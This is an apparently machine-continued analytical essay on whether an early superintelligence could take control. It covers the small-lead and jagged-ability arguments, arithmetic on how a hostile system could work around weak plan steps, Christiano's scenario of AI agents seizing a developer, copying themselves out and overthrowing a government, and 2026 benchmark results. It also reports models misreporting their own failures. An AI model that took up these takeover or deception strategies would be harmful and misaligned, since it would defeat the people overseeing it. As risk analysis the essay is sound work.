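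Grace uses examples from human life to argue that cleverness is a modest advantage. People with an IQ of 130 earn an estimated $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. These comparisons are weaker than they look because a clever person has one body and 24 hours a day, while an AI can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Grace acknowledges that quantity matters. She writes that AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. She also guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, the two advantages that make Bob richer than Alice.

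Some tasks leave little room for anyone to improve. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, forks are already nearly as good as they can be, and even a perfect forecaster could predict only so much because weather is chaotic. Grace suspects that there is a lot of room above the human level in the tasks that matter, but says this is an open question. She concludes that the danger from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

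In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that humanity has grown more powerful through technology rather than better brains, and that AI is more technology of this kind. On this view, a better AI can increase the power of the people who direct it without having much of its own. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting world events or persuasion.

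The outside world limits how quickly intelligence can be turned into power. The program AlphaZero mastered chess after only hours of play against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their mistakes can kill people. Much of what organisations know is not written down, and drugs and economic policies have to be tested on real people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but expect the effects to take decades to spread. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they add that there is no particular level of ability at which everything changes.

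Their distinction usefully draws attention to what people let an AI do, but it is less reassuring when people let it do a great deal. An AI that writes a laboratory's code, runs its experiments and manages its computers can change that environment whether or not anyone meant to give it authority. AI can also spread easily within AI research, because most of the work happens on computers and the companies doing it are eager to adopt their own products.

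### The moving baseline

Comparisons between AI and people usually leave out the tools people use. Grace calls human-level ability "a moving target" because better tools make people more capable. An AI that made pictures on its own in 2022 would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in 2022 who used an image generator. If people keep getting tools with the abilities of earlier AI systems, the newest system might never have an overwhelming advantage in the tasks that matter.

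An independent AI would keep some advantages over a person with tools. There may be no tool with the same abilities. The AI can also consider its final goal at each step, which a tool that does only one part of the job cannot do. It also avoids the delay of passing information between a person and a separate tool. Grace expects this speed advantage to matter most in fast exchanges and least in large projects, where a short delay matters little.

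A superintelligent system trying to take control would face governments, companies and armies, which have property, legal authority and earlier AI. They also own the buildings, chips and power supplies that the new system needs. Earlier AI might also have used up what Christiano calls "free energy", the easy gains that a hostile AI could otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Software flaws are one example, because a later AI can't break in through a flaw that somebody has already repaired. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, mentions that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software this year.

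Rough arithmetic shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose the newest system runs on 10 percent of the world's AI computers and older models run on the other 90 percent. Let one unit be the work that older models do on 1 percent of the computers, so the older models do 90 units in total. Genewein and colleagues estimated that each year, better algorithms triple what the same hardware can do. A system one year ahead would then do 30 units of work on its 10 percent, and a system two years ahead would do 90.

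| Invented situation | Work for the newest system | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| One-year lead, all older models help people | 30 | 90 |
| Two-year lead, all older models help people | 90 | 90 |
| One-year lead, people put only a third of their computers to use | 30 | 30 |
| One-year lead, a third of the older models change sides | 60 | 60 |

In the first situation, people have three times as much AI work on their side, plus their own work and everything they own. In each of the other rows, one plausible change removes that advantage. The calculations leave out both armies and power switches, which favour people, and problems that no number of weaker models could solve, which favour the newest system. They also treat a gain in efficiency as if it were more work of the same kind.

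Williams reports that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete half the time has doubled about every three to four months since 2024. At that rate, this year's best system can complete tasks eight to sixteen times as long as last year's best could, but only about twice as long as a rival's model that is four months behind. So even if progress is steady, whether people face an only slightly stronger opponent depends on how old their own AI is.

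### The replies, and which ones the proponents accept

People might be unable to rely on older AI even if they have plenty of it. Older models may fail under attack, and if the same flawed training methods produced both generations, both may have the same unwanted goals. Christiano answered in 2022 that developers can train AI systems to compete at finding faults in one another's proposals, without depending on the systems' goodwill. But he conceded in the same list that no current plan for aligning AI was very likely to work without a lot of revision. Grace's point about trust also applies to both sides, since people who can't verify an AI's values have reason not to use it as a guard.

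Defenders may also be slow to adopt AI that works. Much of the evidence for this comes from Narayanan and Kapoor. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it. Factories took about forty years after the first electric power stations to gain much productivity from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption restrains AI's influence, and it does when an AI needs people to install it. But it is a weakness when an AI can attack computers that are already connected and defenders are still using old tools. Christiano largely accepts this reply. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of meeting a challenge like this one, and he became less confident after seeing the response to COVID.

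The argument from wide deployment has another gap, because a developer may keep its best system to itself. Rivals and governments would then prepare only for the models they could see. Christiano argued in 2022 that Yudkowsky underestimated how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret and how forcefully governments would respond. But *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a more recent scenario of Christiano's in which a group of AI agents working inside a developer takes control of the company, copies itself out, spreads through the internet in billions of copies and then overthrows the United States government. In that scenario, the rest of the world's AI is either too weak or too late to help.

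The scenario comes from the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He described systems "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers don't take precautions that slow them down. In 2023 he had forecast a 15 percent chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and a 40 percent chance by 2040.

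Christiano's timing has changed much more than his reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that apart from the dates, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano thinks that automated AI research could multiply the labour that goes into the next system, so that a series of small steps takes very little time, but he has not adopted Yudkowsky's idea of a sudden threshold. He also wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, a foreign government could steal the technology during an intelligence explosion, and the developers could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Theft would therefore not make people safer, even though it would keep any one developer's lead small.

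Continuous progress can still be fast. A blog post at Astral Codex Ten compares gradual AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Christiano accepts that a small lead can grow quickly. Grace accepts that AI systems at first too weak to take power might do so later, but she knows of no strong reason to expect very rapid growth near the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff, though they don't predict that progress will stop and they decline to forecast what follows the world they describe.

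Forecasters who disagree about how fast AI will improve may still agree that it could improve quickly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Both think that even a 20 percent chance calls for a plan.

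## The case that its strengths would be uneven

Uneven ability, like a small lead, is a reason to think that people could cope with an early superintelligence. If a system planned badly, misread people or failed at laboratory work, its opponents could exploit those weaknesses however large its average lead was, provided the weaknesses lasted and the system needed the missing skills.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

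The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that AI systems could outperform people at some difficult tasks while struggling with others that seem basic. As Morris and colleagues recount, he found that high-level reasoning needed relatively little computation, while low-level perception needed a great deal. People tend to expect the opposite because they see and walk without conscious effort. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

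The usual explanation is that evolution had far longer to perfect perception and movement than algebra. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) points out that AI has since caught up with people at many skills that evolution rewarded, such as recognising faces and using language. How long ago a skill evolved is therefore a poor guide to which weaknesses will remain. Coey suggests that an AI might reproduce Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from what physicists knew in 1904 and still lose to the best human at selling business software.

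In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) used unevenness to argue against the idea of superintelligence. He held that intelligence has no single dimension, so calling a machine smarter than humans is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but this doesn't make squirrels more intelligent than people overall. He also argued that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. Machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

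*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, a machine could surpass people by being better at every skill, just as every major-league center fielder is better than the blogger at running, throwing and hitting. Kelly's point about trade-offs doesn't rule this out, because trade-offs only limit what a designer can do with given resources, and a machine with enough computing power could give up some performance at every skill and still beat people. But the reply supports a weaker version of Kelly's view, since it predicts that machines will overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, perhaps with a long period in which each is better at something.

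The word "jagged" comes from an experiment first described in a 2023 working paper. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave realistic work to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with OpenAI's GPT-4 and some without. About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks on developing and marketing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster. Human graders scored their work 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for consultants without it. The other half had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. Without AI, 84 percent got the right answer, compared with 71 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who also received a short introduction to using it. The answers written with AI still scored higher for coherence, though.

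The researchers had designed the two jobs to be about equally complex. They pictured the limit of AI's abilities as a jagged frontier, where tasks that seem similar to people can fall on opposite sides. The experiment is good evidence that skilled people could not tell where the frontier ran. It is weaker evidence about how uneven AI's abilities are in general, because the researchers deliberately chose a second job that GPT-4 could not do well without human guidance.

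Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote about "jagged intelligence" in July 2024, after a leading model gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consulting experiment, pointed out the earlier term, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. Karpathy's later review, *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), attributes jaggedness to the different pressures that shape people and machines. It says that evolution selected human brains for keeping a tribe alive in the jungle, while developers train language models to imitate text, earn rewards on mathematics puzzles and win users' approval.

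### Why the gaps might last

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, suggested in an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, that AI may keep improving while remaining bad at important things. She gave four reasons such gaps might persist: some answers are hard to check, some context is hard to write down, some tasks involve adversaries, and some require physical work. She did not mean that progress would be slow or harmless, and she allowed that AI may eventually surpass people at everything.

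Checking matters because reinforcement learning depends on scores. A model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. A computer can test a program or check a numerical answer in seconds, so coding and mathematics have improved very quickly. Nobody can score a business strategy until years later. Even choosing a child's summer camps involves dates, reviews and friends' plans that are hard to turn into a score. Karpathy, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), wrote that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, reports a 2026 talk in which Karpathy said that models superb at code could still get wrong whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away.

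In *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, Knight Lee (2024) applied this reasoning to the struggle for control. The only way to test long-term wisdom is to let an agent make a decision and wait years to see whether it advanced the agent's goals. Evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to do this with people, far longer than AI companies have. If Knight Lee is right, an early system would be weak at one of the skills it most needed to defeat humanity. A commenter, Seth Herd, objected that people mostly learn judgement from stories of other people's successes and failures, which a machine can read too. Knight Lee replied that people tell surprising stories and ones that confirm their beliefs, which limits what anyone can learn from them. But he conceded that an AI might make up for poor intuition by thinking for much longer.

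The difficulty of checking some answers is a good reason to expect an uneven system, but that system could still be dangerous, because some dangerous skills are easy to check. A hacking program either gets into a computer or doesn't, so a model can practise hacking in much the same way as coding. Developers already train models on users' approval, which can teach a model to please people and perhaps to persuade them.

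A job is harder for AI when much of what it requires is not in any document. A programmer can paste code into a model because code is already text. Toner contrasts this with a colleague who manages their research centre's finances through several awkward university portals. Some of the instructions are out of date, and the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception and how to stay on good terms with them. Developers who built an AI for that job might have to start again at the next university. A model that learned on the job would largely solve this problem. But in *The Shape of AI*, an essay on One Useful Thing, Mollick notes that language models do not permanently remember new tasks, and that memory had improved very little by late 2025 while reading, mathematics and reasoning improved rapidly.

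A model that works well for a scientist may also fail when somebody is trying to make it fail. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent reads, or find wording that gets round a model's safeguards. Toner therefore expects AI to be easier to use in a laboratory, where everybody is cooperating, than on the open web or in a war. A system trying to seize power would have opponents trying to deceive it, so this weakness could help people. It could equally help the system, because people would probably rely on AI for their defence, and the system could deceive their models too.

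Physical work is hard to separate from thinking. Robots can already mix powders and measure the results for some materials research, but Toner's husband, a chemist, spends much of his time building parts, finding out why they don't quite work and building others. A senior colleague could advise him by video, which would count as a cognitive task by the usual definition, but the advice would draw on 40 or 50 years of handling equipment. Kelly made a related argument against "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Experiments on cells take days or years, and he thought that physicists a thousand times cleverer would learn nothing new without a particle collider. That goes too far, since a cleverer mind might find a lot in existing data, though it would still need new experiments to settle many questions.

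Toner's causes don't fully explain why a model can answer one question and fail at another that is almost identical. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a test in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the underlying problem is that models are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new cases. Later models often stop making a particular mistake once developers know about it, but poor generalisation would be more serious because it would leave a model dependent on practice even in fields where practice is hard to arrange.

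### What one weak step does to a plan

Whether a gap would stop a dangerous system depends on how often its plans need the missing skill. Suppose a plan has twenty independent steps that must all succeed, so that its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. If the system has a 0.999 chance at nineteen steps and a 0.3 chance at the last, the plan's chance is 0.999¹⁹ × 0.3, or about 0.29. A team of people with a 0.95 chance at every step would do better, at about 0.36, although the system is better at nineteen of the twenty steps. Making the system perfect at those nineteen would raise its chance only to 0.30.

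Economists call this an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Coey uses it to show how firms could benefit from jagged AI by dividing up a job and giving each step to the person or machine that does it better. A hostile system could use the same method, and it would have other ways around its weak step.

| How the system deals with its weak step | Chance that the whole plan works |
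|---|---|
| It tries once | 0.29 |
| It can try five times, and failures cost nothing | 0.82 |
| It can try five times, but each failure has an even chance of exposing the plan | 0.45 |
| A hired person or a tool does the step, with a 0.9 chance of success | 0.88 |
| It finds a plan that needs only the nineteen strong steps | 0.98 |

In the second row, all five attempts fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the step succeeds with probability 0.83 and the plan with probability 0.82. This assumes that the attempts are independent. If the system fails because it has misunderstood something, the fifth attempt may fail for the same reason as the first.

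People would be safest if the system's weak skills were ones whose failures other people notice, such as bribing an official, which leaves a witness when it fails. A failed attempt at designing a molecule may waste only a day in a laboratory. The system has to notice its failures too, or it won't know to try again. Toner describes an experiment in which several AI models competed to sell merchandise online, and Google's Gemini wrote a blog post about the technical bugs that had held it back. All but one of the bugs were its own misplaced clicks. In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude ran a small shop and sometimes gave customers a payment address that it had made up, so it could not receive the money. If the system in the example noticed only half of its failures, its chance of succeeding within five attempts would be 0.45 even if nobody was looking for it.

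When an AI can't do a small part of a task, it can be easy to hire a person to do it. One Useful Thing reports that GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews, which are detailed surveys of medical evidence, in two days, work that would have taken people about twelve work-years. The AI could not open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases. But these limits came from the system's access rather than its intelligence, and an email account would have removed part of the problem.

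The last row of the table is the most worrying. Coey expects firms to create new sequences of tasks in which AI is very reliable at every step, and a system with harmful goals could likewise choose plans made up of steps it does reliably. A weakness would stop it only if every workable plan required the missing skill. Physical work may come closest to being such a skill, since the computers that run an AI need electricity and repairs, but a system could pay people to do that work or deceive them into doing it.

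A system can also become much more effective when its developers fix a single weakness. Raising the weak step's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.999 raises the plan's chance from 0.29 to 0.98. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a problem that holds back a whole system. For more than a year, AI models had been able to summarise a book and plan a presentation, but they had to produce the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. When Google released a much better image generator in 2025, its models could draw each slide as a picture, and the job became far easier. Uneven abilities therefore weaken Christiano's inference that steady technical progress will have steady effects.

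### A specialist or a Golem

Morris and colleagues think jaggedness could make AI either safer or more dangerous. A very jagged system may be a specialist that lacks the breadth to carry out complicated plans across several fields, and so still depends on people. Such a system is arguably less likely to escape human control than one with even abilities. Toner likewise expects "centaurs", or combinations of people and AI, to remain useful for longer if gaps in AI's abilities persist. She considers this a good sign for AI control, which uses restrictions, monitoring and other AI systems to contain a model that people don't trust.

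Morris and colleagues call the dangerous possibility the "Golem Problem", after the powerful clay servant of Jewish legend. The system has superhuman ability in a field such as coding or science but lacks the common sense to use it safely. It might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences, or help someone misuse its abilities. Coey gives the example of an AI that can explain biological weapons well but is bad at judging people's intentions. Knight Lee warns that a system able to engineer self-replicating machines might take over the world with no more strategic skill than a chatbot.

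The same system could be both a specialist and a Golem, since it may cause a catastrophe even if it can't seize control by itself. Its dependence on people is reassuring only if they refuse to help it do harm. System B, the invented example that is superb at technical work but poor at persuasion and planning, has a harmonic mean of about 7, compared with 12 for the evenly superhuman System A. If a human accomplice who scores 10 for persuasion and planning takes over those tasks, the pair scores about 13.

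Complex attacks usually require several abilities at once, so Morris and colleagues treat a rising capability floor as a warning that a system is becoming able to carry them out. They also warn against watching only the floor, because a few very strong abilities could transform society before the weak ones catch up. Coey similarly argues that by the time a highly jagged system's worst ability reaches the human level, its average and best abilities will be far above it. People who wait for the last weakness to disappear before worrying would therefore wait too long. A jagged route also makes a modest superintelligence less likely, because the first system to surpass people at nearly everything might be only slightly ahead in a few fields but would be enormously ahead in many others.

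### Whether AI research would fill the gaps

The main objection to expecting lasting gaps is that once AI systems can do AI research, they could fix their own weaknesses. Toner accepts that this might be right. The argument resembles Bostrom's claim that a system with one superpower could use it to gain the rest. Jaggedness may even help close the gaps. Morris and colleagues note that a shortage of engineering work holds back much AI research, so a model that is excellent at coding could speed up the field even if it has few original ideas. They think jaggedness will probably last, but concede that it may be limited to the present stage of AI and that a sufficiently advanced system might learn whatever it lacks.

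How quickly research can fill a gap in a model's abilities depends on what caused it. If a model can't remember what it learned yesterday, researchers can test new designs on computers. But if there is too little evidence about which strategies succeed over ten years, faster programming won't shorten the wait for more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a view in which such bottlenecks in data, hardware or theory could delay true superintelligence until a decade or more after AI fully automates research.

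*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a simulation to compare how quickly a superintelligent agent and an ordinary one make discoveries by testing hypotheses. When the remaining discoveries were easy to find, the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast. When 75 percent of the hypotheses were unproductive, it was 7.5 times as fast, mainly because the ordinary agent spent so much time on unproductive hypotheses. The superintelligent agent itself needed 12 steps in the easy case and 13 in the hard one. In this model, greater intelligence helps an agent avoid useless experiments, but it must still run the necessary ones. The resulting delay depends on the type of experiment, since twelve tests of a computer program might take an hour and twelve drug trials many years.

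The gaps could also stop mattering even if AI remained uneven, as would happen with System B if all its scores rose far enough. The writer Tomas Pueyo expects this because human abilities stay mostly fixed while AI's keep expanding. Mollick replies that the frontier may be so jagged that even very capable systems never quite cover everything people do. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether jaggedness is a fundamental property of AI or only a result of comparing it with people.

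A discovery about generalisation could settle much of this disagreement. People learn to manage a laboratory or negotiate a treaty without millions of scored attempts. If automated researchers found a way to make AI systems learn as efficiently, those systems could acquire strategic judgement and unwritten knowledge from the limited existing evidence, and several of Toner's causes would matter much less. Sutskever calls the problem fundamental, so the discovery may be difficult, but an AI that excels at research might still make it. Until then, AI systems would have to improve at slow, hard-to-check tasks largely by trying things and waiting for the results.

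## How uneven today's most capable systems are

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous mathematical conjectures, but none of these systems met the standard that one small research organisation sets for its own staff's work. The contrast shows that the most capable systems are still uneven, but it doesn't show how uneven they are or whether they are becoming less so. The answers depend on how researchers measure unevenness, and the usual tests measure weaknesses much better than strengths.

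### Measuring unevenness

Morris and colleagues, whose jaggedness index gives an evenly superhuman machine a score of zero, start from the distance between a model's score on a task and the human average. They divide it by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. They then cap the result at some limit C, such as 3, so that one enormous score can't swamp the rest. The index, J, is the standard deviation of the capped scores across all the tasks:

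z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation, kept between −C and C

J = √(average of (z − z̄)²), where z̄ is the mean of the model's z scores

The worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, on which people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples, and people averaged 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME, so its z score for mathematics is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5, or 1.99. It solved 41 percent of the puzzles, so its z score for those is (41 − 64.2) ÷ 22.8, or −1.02. With two tasks, J is half the difference between the z scores, about 1.50.

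| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Invented model with full marks in mathematics and 98.5 percent on the puzzles | 2.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tests, and its scores were more even because it improved most on the puzzles. The invented model continues this trend. Its puzzle score matches what the leading models had reached by November 2026, according to *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

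Two tasks prove little, and Morris and colleagues offer them only as an illustration. A z score of zero also means something different in each column, since the people who took the mathematics test were much better at mathematics than most people. A more serious problem is that, with only 15 questions to answer, the highest possible score is 2.50, so a model that could only just answer them all would score the same as one that could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

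A harder test wouldn't fully solve this, because the cap also hides how far the strongest abilities exceed people's. Suppose a model is 3 standard deviations above people in mathematics and 1 below them in planning, so J is 2. Its successor is 10 above in mathematics and 1 above in planning. The true spread has risen from 2 to 4.5, but with a cap of 3, J falls from 2 to 1. J is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a system's weak abilities are catching up with people's, which matters most to anyone hoping to exploit those weaknesses, but it can't show whether the strong abilities are pulling further ahead.

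The result also depends on which tasks the tester includes. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) bases its tasks on a psychological theory of human mental abilities. It gives ten points each to general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A well-educated adult would score 100. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. In a comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a reader reported that GPT-5's total falls to about 24 under a scoring method that penalises uneven profiles.

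This profile also has a low ceiling. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure how far AI was from matching a person, so no mathematician or machine can score more than ten points for mathematics.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, rates recent AI models and nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, on the same scales. Epoch AI's original index combines a model's results on many tests into one number. The Policy Lab's version uses a statistical model to infer four separate skills, much as a teacher might infer from a set of exam results that a pupil is strong in algebra and weak in essay writing.

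| Skill | Tests that define it | Best models at the end of August 2026 | Forecast if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Hard questions in chemistry, biology and mathematics | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic work | Long tasks, such as freelance projects and software repairs | About level with a skilled generalist | Above a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
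| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Above average people but below experts | Level with an expert by spring 2027 and with top performers by mid-2028 |

The row for the fourth skill, answering older and easier questions, is weak evidence because nobody had given those tests to the leading models. The other rows also rest on sparse data. Only 6 percent of the possible pairings of a test with a model or human group had a score, so the researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. In four of ten runs, the analysis reached a different solution, in which the best models were still worse than average people at the puzzles but were about to overtake every human group at agentic work. Both solutions fit the scores equally well, so we can't tell from the data whether puzzles or agentic work was the models' greater weakness.

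The first row is also less impressive than it looks. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81 percent and experts with doctorates scored 43 percent. But every model since 2023 has outperformed people on this skill, and the 2023 models were certainly not better scientists than people. The researchers concluded that these tests mainly reward broad recall.

### The mathematical results of 2026

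Original mathematics is better evidence of a peak, because a new proof can't come from memory. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July somebody using Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to a long-standing claim in algebra, the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to check and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture,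 a well-known problem about networks, by the end of that month.

Larger results followed in the autumn. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The same month, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics of particle physics. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Linford (2026) in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*.

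Tests are no longer useful for measuring how high this peak is. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalled predicting that models would score 32 percent on it by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 percent by September. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, the highest possible score according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

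Today's systems are uneven even where they are strongest. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation, and its rank measures how rich its set of rational solutions is. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) covered a series of AI-assisted searches that raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searchers relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and no person or AI has worked out whether ranks have an upper limit. People couldn't exploit this limit on AI's mathematical ability, because they are stuck on the same question. The reliance on an old human idea is still a useful contrast with the Jacobian counterexample, which a search of this kind probably would not have found.

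General models have also begun to do work that used to require specialised AI. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 proteins shaped by GPT-6.2 and made in a laboratory attached to their targets.

Different companies' models are strongest in different fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematical version of Epoch AI's index, but its 164 for software engineering was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on GDPx's 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, but called it bad at software engineering. They chose fields in which they expect the best models to be most valuable,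 such as chip design and finance, and left out others, such as government and real estate, so a high average on GDPx doesn't show ability across the whole economy.

Because of these differences, a group of AI models could also have the "mosaic intelligence" that Imas and colleagues see in human teams. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of older models for as many new and coherent answers as they could produce to 155 scientific questions. One model was strongest in neuroscience and weak in fundamental physics, while another did well on condensed matter and less well on nanoscience. Groups of models that built on one another's answers produced more ideas than any single model. A hostile system that could recruit or steal a rival company's model might therefore make up for weaknesses that its own copies share.

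### Professional work

The most recent evidence of a broad weakness comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. It gave models the kind of work its employees do regularly, such as planning research projects, designing graphics and drafting short articles, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. Two Claude models did, however, match a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index.

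An earlier round, in October, shows what the percentages mean. It used six models and eleven tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent, meaning their work satisfied 65 percent of the items on the graders' checklists. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't put AI 65 percent of the way to automating the work, because the models may have satisfied the easier items. They say they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

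Most of the failures were of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing such a small budget of text that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer given the same task made a clear one. In the November round, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which could keep a system from noticing when a step of its plan had failed.

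The graders in Epoch AI's test know the work well, but eleven tasks at one organisation are a small sample, and some of the shortfall may reflect a house style that a skilled newcomer would also have to learn. The results are also changing quickly. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's average rose from 65 to 82 percent between versions 5.1 and 5.2, while Astra's did not change.

Larger tests found similar problems in slightly older models. Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. The College Fix's *Far from human-level* reports that every system tested, including Fable 5, failed every task in the exam's hardest tier. AA-Briefcase tests long office projects whose details are scattered across many files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 ranked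 first on it but fully solved only 3 percent of the 91 tasks. Both results reflect very strict scoring, under which a useful report can fail because of one missed detail, and neither includes the models released since.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a test in which Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a website covering 35 major works, with notes drawn from Auden's published criticism, and Mollick found no major errors in it. But the first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game in which visitors rang bells. The model noticed none of these problems itself, though it could fix each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out. He now calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks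 done on a computer.

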